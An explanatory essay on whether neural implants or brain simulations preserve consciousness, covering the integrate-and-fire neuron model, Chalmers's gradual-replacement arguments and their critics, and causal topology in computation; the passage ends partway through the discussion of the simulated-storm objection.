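# Brain Implants and Brain Simulations: Does a Functional Replacement Share What Matters About a Neuron?

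## Two ways to replace a neuron

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends its own. Engineers and philosophers have proposed two kinds of substitute for it. A neural implant is a physical device that sits in the nervous system and exchanges signals with living cells. A software neuron is a model of the cell whose states a computer stores as numbers and updates with a program. In principle, either could produce the same output as the original cell at the same times. But the implant delivers charge or molecules to the surrounding tissue, while the program changes the contents of a computer's memory. Which properties of the cell does each substitute keep, and does consciousness depend on any of the properties it loses?

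### How a neuron works

The inside of a neuron is electrically negative relative to the fluid outside because ions (atoms that carry charge) are unevenly spread across the cell's membrane. *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, Byrne's textbook chapter for medical students, explains that the cell holds far more potassium than its surroundings and that its membrane lets potassium through easily, so positive potassium ions drift out and leave negative charge behind. That negative charge pulls the ions back. The voltage settles close to the point where these two effects balance, shifted slightly by sodium leaking in, and is often around −60 millivolts (thousandths of a volt).

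Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. Small pushes produce small changes that fade. If the voltage climbs to a threshold, about −45 millivolts in one of Byrne's examples, the cell fires a spike, also called an action potential. *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes a spike as a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, without changing shape. A stronger stimulus makes the cell fire more often but doesn't make the spikes bigger.

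The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. At the most common kind in the vertebrate brain, an arriving spike triggers the release of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into a tiny gap. Receptors on the far side detect the transmitter, channels open, ions flow in, and the receiving cell's voltage shifts by about one millivolt. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that about 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window to make the next cell fire. A single cortical neuron often connects to more than 10,000 others.

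At a chemical synapse, an electrical signal is converted into a chemical one and then back into an electrical one. To take part in this process, an implant needs a transducer, the component that converts between the cells' signals, such as ions and transmitters, and the implant's own.

### Consciousness and functional role

Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling pain. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long survey of theories of consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) call this phenomenal consciousness and distinguish it from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Someone whose neurons had all been replaced by perfect substitutes would still say "that hurts" and pull their hand away from the stove, so access consciousness would survive more or less by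 design, but it is an open question whether the pain would still feel like anything.

A part's functional role is what it does in a system: which inputs it responds to, how its state changes, and what it passes on. Functionalism is the view that functional roles determine mental states, whatever material fills those roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified example. Suppose pain is the state that tends to result from bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong, the desire for that state to end, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Then anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, including a Martian with silicon insides.

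The roles in that example belong to mental states of a whole creature, and a single neuron has no pains or beliefs. A neuron's role matters to a functionalist because the larger pattern consists of many small roles like it. If replacements preserve every small role and its connections, they should preserve the large roles too.

Computational functionalism makes a stronger claim than functionalism: that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues complain that the literature repeatedly conflates the two. The heart shows why someone might accept functionalism but not computational functionalism. Anything that pumps blood fills the heart's role, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium, but a program that calculates blood flow doesn't pump any. Similarly, a functionalist could hold that the role of pain includes real effects on hormones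 and on the regulation of the body, which a plastic part might have but a calculation alone would not.

### One equation, three realisations

In 1907 the French physiologist Louis Lapicque described a neuron as a simple electrical circuit, and modellers still use his idea under the name of the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The cell membrane is a good insulator, so it stores charge like a capacitor. It also leaks a little, like a resistor. Any current I that enters the cell must therefore either leak out or charge the membrane:

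I = (V − V_rest)/R + C dV/dt

Here V is the membrane voltage, V_rest its resting value, R the resistance of the leak and C the capacitance, which measures how much charge the membrane holds per volt. Multiplying through by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives the usual form:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

The last part of the model is a rule for spikes. When V reaches the threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets V to a lower value, in this example the resting value.

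Take R = 50 megaohms and C = 0.4 nanofarads, so that τ is 20 milliseconds, and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. Now feed in a steady 0.4 nanoamps. Since RI is 20 millivolts, the voltage heads for 20 millivolts above rest along the curve

V − V_rest = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20)),

with t in milliseconds. It crosses 15 when e^(−t/20) has fallen to one quarter, which happens at t = 20 ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds. After the reset the climb starts again, so the model fires about 36 times a second.

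The role also includes how the neuron would have responded to inputs it never received. At 0.8 nanoamps it would have fired after 9 milliseconds, and at 0.25 nanoamps it would have levelled off at 12.5 millivolts without firing. A substitute that got the 28 milliseconds right but these other cases wrong would be more like a recording than a replacement.

In a living cell, V is the voltage across a fatty membrane a few millionths of a millimetre thick. By the time V reaches threshold, the membrane has gained about six trillionths of a coulomb of charge, or roughly 37 million ions' worth. The equation describes only this rise to threshold. The cell produces the spike through membrane channels whose conductance changes with voltage, and the model replaces that process with a rule.

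An engineer can build the second realisation from a 0.4-nanofarad capacitor, a 50-megaohm resistor and a small battery for the resting voltage. Like Lapicque's circuit, it cannot produce spikes by itself, so it also needs a component that detects 15 millivolts and a switch that drains the capacitor. Electrons carry the charge instead of ions, but a voltmeter across the capacitor shows a real voltage that rises by the same amount in the same 28 milliseconds as in the cell, and the same amount of charge builds up. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* gives the shared equation different names for different readers: a linear differential equation for a mathematician, a leaky integrator for an electrical engineer and a passive membrane for a neuroscientist.

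The program needs only a stored number x, the millivolts above rest, and an instruction to add one twentieth of (20 − x) to it for every simulated millisecond. Starting from 0, x becomes 1, then 1.95, then about 2.85, and it passes 15 at the 28th step. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, x passes 15 at 27.7 milliseconds, almost exactly the true value. Programmers commonly code neurons this way. *The Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron*, a tutorial for users of the Python library snnTorch, derives its coded neuron from the same laws of current and charge.

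The computer's internal workings resemble the cell less than its output suggests. The program doesn't fix how long a step takes, so the 28 simulated milliseconds may pass in a microsecond or an hour. Nothing in the memory physically rises with the simulated voltage, either. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on brain-like hardware, makes the general point that when a quantity in a digital simulation grows by some percentage, the charges that encode it do not grow in proportion. In the common 32-bit format, for instance, changing 7.5 to 15 switches one bit on and another off, so the simulated voltage doubles while the number of charged memory cells stays the same.

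All three systems share the equation and the spike times it produces. The membrane and the circuit also have voltages and charges that change in real time. Only the cell has ion channels, a metabolism and a membrane that it repairs.

Lapicque worked decades before anyone knew how spikes arise, and Abbott (1999), in *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, takes his success to show that one can study a neuron's function without understanding its mechanism. This lesson is about scientific method, and it leaves open whether the equation captures everything that matters about a neuron. Modellers leave out the shape of the spike because spikes from a given neuron all look alike, so only their number and timing can carry information. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict signals, but it does not show that experience depends on the signals alone.

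### From a transplanted cell to a brain in software

Many possible replacements lie between the living cell and the program. The one that changes the least is another neuron, perhaps grown from stem cells in a laboratory. It keeps all the biology but may still fail as a replacement, because it has to form the same connections as the old cell, with the same strengths.

The next kind of device works with ions or transmitters, as neurons do. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* lists several experimental examples, including an organic device that researchers joined to dopamine-releasing cells to make a half-living synapse. The device's half contains no living cells, but it uses some of the same chemistry as the brain.

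An analogue circuit lacks a neuron's internal chemistry, but its voltages still rise and fall continuously, as in the capacitor example. Those voltages are not necessarily on the same scale as the brain's. One silicon neuron from 1991 produces pulses of about a volt, roughly ten times the size of a biological spike.

The other replacement is a digital chip with transducers. Input sensors detect voltages or transmitters and convert them into numbers, which a processor uses to update a neuron model. An output transducer then converts the result into a current or a release of transmitter. A good enough device of this kind would have the same effects on neighbouring cells as the analogue one.

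The processor can be outside the head. In one much-discussed route to "uploading" a mind, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it and takes its place. The receptors and effectors stay where they were, and a radio link connects them to a computer elsewhere that does the processing. *Replacing Neurons*, a blog post on a Boston University site, describes a similar hypothetical replacement for a whole region, the visual area MT, which the brain needs for seeing motion. Thousands of electrodes would carry the region's inputs to a computer model, and more electrodes would carry the model's outputs back to the brain.

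At the far end, the whole brain is in software. There are no transducers between neurons, because a "spike" is now a number that the program copies or adds somewhere else in memory. Transducers may still connect the program to a camera or a robot body, or there may be none at all.

This ordering makes it hard to draw a simple contrast between implants and simulations. The digital chip is a neural implant by every ordinary standard, since it is a physical device that exchanges signals with living cells. But its processor runs a neuron model, perhaps the update rule above, in which a stored number represents the membrane voltage. The line between implant and simulation falls inside the device, somewhere between the transducer and the processor. Moving the processor from the skull to a server room would lengthen the connection without changing the computation.

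Anyone who trusts the implant but not the simulation therefore has to say what makes the difference. It might be the transducers, which produce real electrical and chemical effects. But then they have to explain what happens to consciousness as digital neurons replace adjacent cells and the transducers between them become unnecessary. Or it might be the physical workings of the device, so that the analogue circuit preserves what matters and the digital chip doesn't, even though both send the same signals to neighbouring neurons. Someone who trusts both the implant and the simulation must instead explain why losing everything but the pattern of signals does no harm.

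### Simulated atoms and real atoms

The integrate-and-fire model is about as simple as a neuron model gets. A reader who commented on *Replacing Neurons* argued that a program could come close to a neuron's real input and output only if someone built the virtual cell "from the atom up". The blog's reply was that such fine detail may make no difference to what the neuron does electrochemically. Both arguments are about how much detail a model needs to predict a neuron's behavior, which is a separate question from whether a perfectly accurate model of a brain would be conscious.

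Two imaginary cases are easy to confuse. An atom-by-atom simulation is a computer model that tracks every atom of a brain. A physical copy is a second brain assembled from real atoms in the same arrangement. The copy weighs as much as the original, needs oxygen, and has neurons resting at −60 millivolts. The simulation represents the weight, oxygen and voltages as numbers, and the hardware running it has a different weight and different voltages.

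Philosophers disagree little about the copy. Chandaria and colleagues describe physicalism, as usually understood, as the view that the physical facts determine all the facts. On that view, an exact copy in the same surroundings would be conscious if the original was. Dualists who believe that reliable laws connect brains with experiences would expect the same result, because the same laws would apply to the same physical state.

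A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, however detailed the simulation, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Chandaria and colleagues use these two examples in reply to the philosopher John Searle, arguing that the hurricane comparison does not by itself settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. A simulation keeps the properties that depend only on abstract organisation and loses those that depend on the physical material, and the dispute is over which kind of property consciousness is. More detail makes a simulation more accurate, but if consciousness depends on the physical material, even simulating every atom will not produce it.

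### Three positions

Most of the disagreement is between three views.

- **Organisation is enough.** Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues from imagined cases of gradual replacement by silicon chips that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience, whatever the material.
- **Organisation must be physically built.** On this view the pattern of causes and effects has to hold among the physical parts themselves, so that a suitable analogue brain might be conscious when a program computing the same behaviour on an ordinary computer is not.
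- **Living tissue is needed.** Biological naturalism, which Searle championed, holds that consciousness depends on biological properties that ordinary computers lack, much as digestion takes real acids and enzymes.

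## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

In the best-known argument that organisation is enough for experience, a surgeon replaces one of a conscious person's neurons with a silicon chip that does the same job, then replaces another, and continues until no neurons remain. If the all-silicon brain has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacements, and Chalmers argues that no account of how it disappeared is believable.

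### Where the thought experiment came from

The thought experiment began as an objection to Searle (1980), who argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program could never be enough for thinking, because a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary in the same journal, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined chips gradually replacing your brain cells, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, you would probably go on talking exactly as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. What other people took for words would be noises that the circuits made you produce.

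Pylyshyn found this belief astonishing. He also pressed Searle to say which level of material mattered (cells, protein molecules or atoms), since something made of other material could simulate any level Searle named. But Pylyshyn's story is about meaning, not experience, and he doesn't describe what life would be like for the patient halfway through the replacement.

Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, turned the operation into a series of cases. His patient, Fred, has his neurons replaced one at a time by homunculi, tiny people who do the neurons' work. Each knows a great deal about neurophysiology and carries a device that can read and change the state of a neuron. Cuda was arguing against people like Searle, who think that the mind is physical but reject functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator built of water pipes would be conscious. A skull full of homunculi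 is about as outlandish as the water pipes, but small steps connect it to an ordinary conscious man, so anyone who denies that the last Fred is conscious has to account for the Freds in between.

Chalmers asked what those in-between cases would experience. He published the argument in 1995 and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* in 1996.

### What has to stay the same

For Chalmers, a system's functional organisation consists of the functional roles of all its components and the connections between them. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and if they are in corresponding states at the same time. The second condition is needed because a sleeping twin might share your organisation without sharing your experiences. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.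 His principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences.

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Opponents of the principle believe that an isomorph could have no qualia or could have different ones, seeing blue where you see red. The usual support for absent qualia is Ned Block's example of the population of China organised like a brain. Block found it bizarre that such a crowd would have a mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should have one, and yet they do. Chalmers wanted an argument that didn't depend on which of these seems stranger.

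### Fading qualia

The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could exist without having any experience. Call it Robot.
2. A series of intermediate cases then links the person to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all have the same functional organisation.
3. Because the organisation never changes, behaviour and judgement never change either. Everyone in the series says and believes the same things about their experience.
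4. The person has vivid experience and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either stops suddenly or fades.
5. A sudden stop is very implausible, because replacing one neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience.
6. Fading is very implausible too, because a rational, conscious being with nothing wrong with its thinking would be mistaken about almost everything it was experiencing.
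7. So the supposition in premise 1 is very probably false, and a silicon isomorph of a conscious person would be conscious.

Chalmers illustrates premise 6 with a man called Joe, who is about halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is deafening and his head is throbbing. But if experience fades, he sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He isn't lying, and he isn't confused in any way that a psychologist could detect. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about his own experience.

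Joe's case differs from falling asleep, when your ability to report on your experience and respond to the world dims along with the experience itself. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers answers that their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, while Joe reasons as well as anyone. He also doesn't think the argument repeats the old puzzle in which removing grains one by one seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. That puzzle works by ignoring the borderline cases, whereas Chalmers allows that there could be a continuum and gives a separate reason for doubting that anyone in the middle of it could be like Joe.

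Searle attacked premise 3. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he imagined a patient who realises with horror that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. The patient is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers objects that there is no room for the horrified thought unless thoughts can change with no change in any process in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the thought.

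What about premise 5? Chalmers says that a sudden stop would need a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know, since in every known fundamental law one quantity depends continuously on another. Sebastián and Martínez (2024) tried to show that experience could vanish without such a break. In their model the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L reflects the number of active neurons. If L is −0.24, H can settle at about 0.77. If L is −0.26, the only value at which H can settle is zero. So a small loss of neurons can take someone from fairly vivid experience to none. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that they give no positive reason to think experience obeys an equation like this. And even in the model, H passes through every value between 0.77 and zero on its way down, which brings back the fading that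 the equation was supposed to avoid.

### Dancing qualia

If the fading argument works, the silicon isomorph is conscious, but it might still see blue where you see red. Intermediate cases don't rule this out, because someone halfway through the replacement might see purple, vividly and in full detail, and call it "red" as he always has. Chalmers therefore has another argument against this possibility.

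Suppose that you see red, your isomorph sees blue, and your brain is replaced a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one of the ten steps must change the experience noticeably. The systems before and after that step differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have clearly different experiences. For simplicity, say that one is you, seeing red, and the other is Bill, seeing blue.

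Now a surgeon builds a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and installs it in your head as a backup for the corresponding neurons. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so their states stay in step, but a switch determines which one sends its outputs to the rest of your brain. You are your old self while your neurons are connected, but switching to the silicon circuit makes you Bill in every way that matters, so the apple on your desk should change from red to blue. Its colour should change again each time the switch is flipped.

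But you wouldn't notice anything. Your organisation after each flip is the same as it would have been without the flip, so you wouldn't be disposed to gasp or even pause. You could stare at the apple with full attention while the colour you experienced changed completely, and still believe that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's mistake.

The same switch also works against absent qualia, in which case the experience would alternate between vivid and tepid. Chalmers adds that if changing a circuit's material could change experience, our qualia might already be dancing. The brain constantly exchanges and rearranges its molecules while its cells keep their functions, and evolution would not select for keeping a property constant if it makes no difference to behaviour.

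The argument can't rule out very small differences, because a shift from dark red to a slightly darker red would go unnoticed in any case. It also can't rule out changes at the edge of vision, where nobody is attending, or differences due purely to a system's speed or history. Chalmers thinks these possibilities are too arbitrary to worry about. In 1996 he considered a version of the dancing argument the stronger of the two, but Mogensen reports that he now prefers the fading argument.

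Somebody could in principle perform the experiment, but as Chalmers says, we already know the result. The patient would report steady red throughout and be more convinced than ever. An opponent would predict the same report, so the operation wouldn't settle the matter for anyone else.

### What exactly follows

The conclusion of both arguments is that *if* something has the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. This leaves open whether silicon could ever have that organisation. If neurons do something no chip can do, the principle could still be true, but there would be no silicon isomorphs for it to apply to.

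Chalmers accepts that an unconscious isomorph is conceivable, but he thinks the laws of nature rule it out. His conclusion is compatible with some forms of both physicalism and dualism.

The arguments directly concern physical devices wired into a brain. Chalmers's chips are digital, with transducers, so if he is right, they preserve experience as well as analogue circuits would, provided both have the right organisation. Extending this conclusion from a network of such chips to a whole brain run as a program on one ordinary computer requires a further argument.

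### Could it be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious?

Mogensen rejects the choice in premise 4 because he thinks there is something between a sudden stop and a fade. He considers a biological theory on which the vivid experience of the game *is* a certain pattern of activity spread across the brain, much as water is H₂O. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it still counts as brain activity, since there is presumably no exact number of neurons that a brain must contain.

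He compares Joe's case to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of somebody else. Likewise, Joe never has a faint pink experience. It is indeterminate whether he has the original, vivid experience, and he definitely has no other.

Some invented numbers show how this avoids a sudden stop. Suppose a brain has 100 neurons, and any cut-off from 40 to 60 replacements would be an acceptable way to make "brain activity" precise. On one standard theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it holds for every acceptable cut-off. So it is true that the patient has the vivid experience after 30 replacements, false after 70, and neither after 50. It is also not true that the experience stops between 50 and 51 replacements, because that holds for only one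 of the cut-offs. No particular step is the one at which experience stops, and nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about what they are experiencing.

A worry remains. Every acceptable cut-off falls at some step, so the theory still makes it true that experience stops at some step, even though it isn't true of any particular step that experience stops there. Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't discover, and for them there really is a last conscious case. Mogensen argues that neither group should be embarrassed by this. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the handwriting fades until the page is blank, but the socks it describes never become paler. They are bright yellow in the last legible sentence, and after that there is no sentence. If experience is like this,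 whatever carries it can decay while the scene it presents stays vivid to the end. On this version of his reply, Mogensen rejects premise 5, because a sudden stop would be neither arbitrary nor mysterious.

The case is harder if the surgeon starts by replacing all the neurons that handle vision and leaves the rest alone. If this left Joe blind but otherwise conscious, he would be just as badly mistaken as before, since he would still insist that he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen needs the assumption he calls neural holism, on which the activity that handles sound or pain is conscious only as part of the pattern across the whole brain. With silicon visual areas, that whole pattern still includes visual information. Either it still counts as brain activity and Joe sees and hears as before, or it doesn't and he experiences nothing, or the matter is indeterminate, so he is never blind but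 otherwise conscious. People with damage to the visual cortex differ because their overall pattern has no visual information in it.

Chalmers can reply that consciousness doesn't have borderline cases. Many philosophers share this intuition, but Mogensen says there are few explicit arguments for it, and that a sharp boundary is hard to reconcile with the slow evolution of humans from single cells. The reply also comes close to begging the question, since anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity already has a reason to think it vague. Chalmers could instead deny holism, but this would be awkward because he accepts a form of it himself. Some philosophers do deny it, because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But local activity might not be available to introspection, so their view casts doubt on premise 6.

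A better reply might be to ask why experience should depend on whether a pattern counts as brain activity when nothing the system does depends on it. On the biological theory, experience does depend on this, and Mogensen doesn't try to prove the theory. He shows that someone who already holds it can keep it without believing in anyone like Joe, which is enough to weaken an argument meant to make the theory look untenable.

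On his account, the patient definitely still has the original experience early in the series, so replacing a modest number of neurons would do no harm. Unexpectedly, this means that a patient could do perfectly well with an implant made of a material that would leave them unconscious if it replaced the whole brain.

### Why trust what Joe says?

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, attacks premise 6. Chalmers wrote the argument for people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. These people don't take Robot's word for it when it says that it has vivid experiences, so it is unclear why they should trust someone in the middle of the series. A case close to Robot deserves nearly as much suspicion as Robot, and so does the case next to that. We could extend our trust in the original human down the series or our distrust of Robot up it, and the set-up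 gives us no reason to stop at any particular point.

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe would misjudge his own experience. On a far too simple model, people introspect by means of a small module in the brain, which queries the visual areas and forms a judgement from the signal that comes back. If the visual areas are replaced with silicon and the module is left alone, the silicon will, by design, return exactly the signal that the neurons would have returned. So if silicon can't support experience, the module will produce the judgement that there is a vivid experience of red when there isn't one. The dancing case works in the same way. Schwitzgebel compares it to looking at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. Even someone with excellent eyes will judge the tree to be green.

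Chalmers answers the comparison with Robot by saying that if Robot has no experience, there is in a sense nobody there to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious subject who is wrong about his own mind. But this doesn't deal with the module. Premise 6 rests on the claim that conscious people are normally good judges of their experience when they are attentive and rational, and the operation changes something that ability might depend on. Block makes a related point, which Mogensen discusses. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working properly because it has the same organisation as a healthy one, but the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters.

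Vacchablogga's philosophy blog post *fading qualia* compares Chalmers's principle, that no rational being with nothing functionally wrong can be systematically out of touch with its experience, with a narrower one that covers only beings made of what humans are made of. Every human so far fits both principles, so the existing evidence doesn't favor either. Performing the replacement wouldn't help, because the patient would say the same things whichever was true. The wider principle is simpler, but if simplicity decides the matter, a functionalist could appeal to it directly, without the replacement argument.

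But if we give up the wider principle and accept that the wrong material can make a rational being systematically mistaken about its experience, we need a reason to think that neurons aren't the wrong material. Natural selection doesn't provide one, since a creature that was wrong about its experiences but otherwise functioned identically would leave just as many offspring. The post concludes that we have a practical reason to assume the wider principle when building theories of consciousness, which have to rely on what people know about their own experience, but that this isn't a good enough reason to upload your mind. Similarly, if a drug's developers had to make an assumption to get started, and the drug would be safe only if that assumption were true, you would still want someone to test the drug before you took it.

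If this is right, premise 6 is more like a working assumption than a finding. Schwitzgebel doesn't reject the conclusion, and he has argued for something similar on the separate ground that humans would otherwise have to be suspiciously lucky to be among the few intelligent species in the universe made of the right stuff for consciousness.

### Does anyone experience the dance?

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise an objection that applies only to the dancing argument. They accept that it would be absurd for someone to experience dancing colours and not notice, but they deny that flipping the switch would make anyone experience them. They think Chalmers moves without argument from a *change of experience* to an *experience of change*.

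They call the patient Bob and name the two systems that the switch creates. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the living visual cortex connected, and SiliBob is the same body and brain with the silicon cortex connected. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. Flipping the switch changes the experience associated with the body, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences a change from red to blue.

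To experience a change, you have to compare the present with a memory. On their account, remembering a colour means reconstructing it with some of the same machinery you use for seeing. SiliBob therefore uses the silicon cortex to remember the apple, and he remembers it as blue. It looks blue to him now and seems to have been blue all along. They add that SiliBob's physical state just after the flip is the same as it would have been if the silicon cortex had always been connected. Since Chalmers holds that laws tie experiences to physical states, SiliBob's experience must be the same in both situations, and in one of them there was no change to notice. They therefore think the gap in the argument can't be repaired.

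Chalmers could reply that they have only moved the mistake. If CarboBob and SiliBob are the same person, he is now wrong about what he saw a second ago, even though he has been looking straight at it, which is almost as strange as missing the change. If they are different people, switching a small part of a brain replaces one person with another. Chalmers limited the replaced part to a tenth of the brain to make that hard to believe, and concedes that it would be a reasonable claim if the part were as large as half. Van Heuveln and colleagues would rather not count people at all, because whether you count by material or by organisation depends on which side you already take. This dispute doesn't affect the fading argument, because Joe is wrong about the experience he is having now and doesn't need to compare it with an earlier one.

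### Does the set-up assume the equivalence?

Some critics object to premise 2, before the argument reaches fading or dancing qualia. Štěpán Los, in *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, objects on biological grounds that Chalmers assumes neurons and chips are equivalent when he ought to establish it. Godfrey-Smith (2023) similarly complains that philosophers have got used to talking as though there were such a thing as a perfect functional duplicate of a person's brain.

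Chalmers assumes that a chip could match a neuron's *function*, but the charge that he assumes it would be as good at producing *experience* is mistaken. He starts by supposing the opposite, that Robot feels nothing, and tries to show that this leads to something unbelievable. He gives no detailed evidence for the assumption about function, remarking only that we already have artificial limbs and that he sees no reason in principle why an artificial neuron should be impossible. He thinks merely practical difficulties, such as chips not fitting inside the skull, are irrelevant to the principle. Some pairs of systems would still allow gradual replacement, and it would be odd if organisation determined experience only for those.

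If only living cells can do everything that neurons do, Chalmers can keep his principle but can't apply it to silicon. It may also fail to apply to a particular implant, since a chip might reproduce a neuron's spikes perfectly and still miss some slower chemical effect on the surrounding cells. If that effect changes how the patient would think or act, the patient is no longer a functional isomorph of their former self, and the argument gives no reason to think their experience stays the same.

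## The case that a running simulation is as good as an implant

If Chalmers's replacement argument works, a brain of silicon chips wired together like neurons would be conscious. But when a whole brain is run as a program on one computer, there is no separate device for each neuron, and one processor does the work of billions of cells in turn. To extend the argument to the program, a defender has to show that the program keeps the chips' organisation and that nothing else about the chips mattered. The fullest attempt is Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012.

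### Causal topology

Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. It doesn't depend on what the parts are made of or how the connections between them work. An engineer could stretch a telephone exchange, move it to another town, or replace its mechanical links with electrical ones without changing its causal topology, as long as each part still affected the others in the same way.

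A property that survives every change of this kind is an organisational invariant, but most properties are not. A plane parked on a runway can have the causal topology it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If you replaced a stomach bit by bit with metal parts that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop digesting food.

Chalmers thinks that mental properties are an exception. He takes learning, perception and belief to be defined by what they do, so anything with the right causal topology has them, provided that it is in the right surroundings (knowing that it is raining, for example, requires rain). Experience isn't defined by what it does, so he relies on the dancing qualia argument, which, if it succeeds, shows that anything with a brain's causal topology has that brain's experiences. He then needs to show that running a program can give a computer that topology.

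### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers formally describes a causal topology using a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. A CSA specifies parts, the possible states of each part, and rules that determine each part's next state from the input and the current states of all the parts. A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into parts, normally separate regions of space, whose states correspond to the CSA's and reliably change as the rules require.

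A tiny system that Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use for a related purpose makes a good example. It has two parts, x and y, each of which is either 0 or 1, and an input u, which is also 0 or 1. The rules are

next x = y

next y = x ⊕ u,

where x ⊕ u is 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise. Start with x = 1 and y = 0, and keep the input at 0. The parts pass the 1 back and forth for ever, so x goes 1, 0, 1, 0. But if the input is 1 at the first step, both parts become 0, and they stay at 0 until another 1 comes in. There are eight combinations of x, y and u, and a machine that implements this CSA must be disposed to respond correctly to all eight, including any that never come up. Chalmers uses the same requirement to answer the charge that anything can be said to compute anything.

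A recording of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 doesn't meet the requirement, because changing one digit has no effect on the next. Shawn Mikula, who had developed a way of preserving mouse brains for mapping, described a similar recording when he answered his critics in the online discussion *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*. He imagined recording which of a brain's 100 billion neurons fired in each millisecond of one second, turning the record into 1,000 pictures, and playing them in a loop as an animated GIF. He argued that if simulating neural activity is enough for consciousness, the GIF should be conscious, which is absurd. One reader replied that deleting a pixel from one frame wouldn't change the next frame. The reader is right under Chalmers's definition, so the GIF isn't a counterexample to Chalmers's view.

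A computer can implement the two-part CSA with one memory cell for x and another for y. A simple processor changes one cell at a time, and if it overwrites x first, it loses the old value needed to compute y. It therefore has to keep a temporary copy of that value in a third cell. The CSA leaves out this copy because it describes the machine only before and after each complete update.

Brown argues in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that CSAs don't represent algorithms clearly and are too powerful, since a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. This may not be a fault for Chalmers's purposes, because he wants to describe causal organisation, and he thinks the important organisation in a brain is at about the level of neurons. But it means two machines can implement the same CSA while getting from one state to the next in very different ways. Someone who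 thinks consciousness depends on how a machine moves between states won't accept that sharing a CSA is enough.

Another worry is that voltages in a brain vary continuously, whereas each part of an ordinary CSA has a limited number of states. Chalmers replies that noise in the brain would constantly disrupt any mental process that depended on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. A program that rounds off the later decimals will therefore still behave as the brain might have behaved with slightly different noise.

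To extend this argument from behaviour to experience, Kanai and Ma assume that the difference in experience between two systems is never more than some fixed multiple of the difference in their organisation. A nearly perfect simulation would then have nearly the same experience. The assumption is reasonable, but it would fail if experience could collapse after a tiny loss of neurons, as in Sebastián and Martínez's model.

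### The storm and the calculator

To many people, the obvious objection is that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives a recent version, in which a perfect weather simulation captures all of a storm's structure and behaviour but still isn't wet. By the same reasoning, a program could capture all of a brain's structure and behaviour and feel nothing.

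Chalmers answers that a hurricane has to involve wind and air, so being a hurricane is not an organisational invariant. A computer model with the right causal topology only simulates properties that depend on particular materials, but it *replicates* those that depend on organisation alone. Addition depends only on organisation, so a simulated calculator really does add. Chandaria and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a digital tikka masala, which is not a tikka masala, and digital currency, which is real currency.

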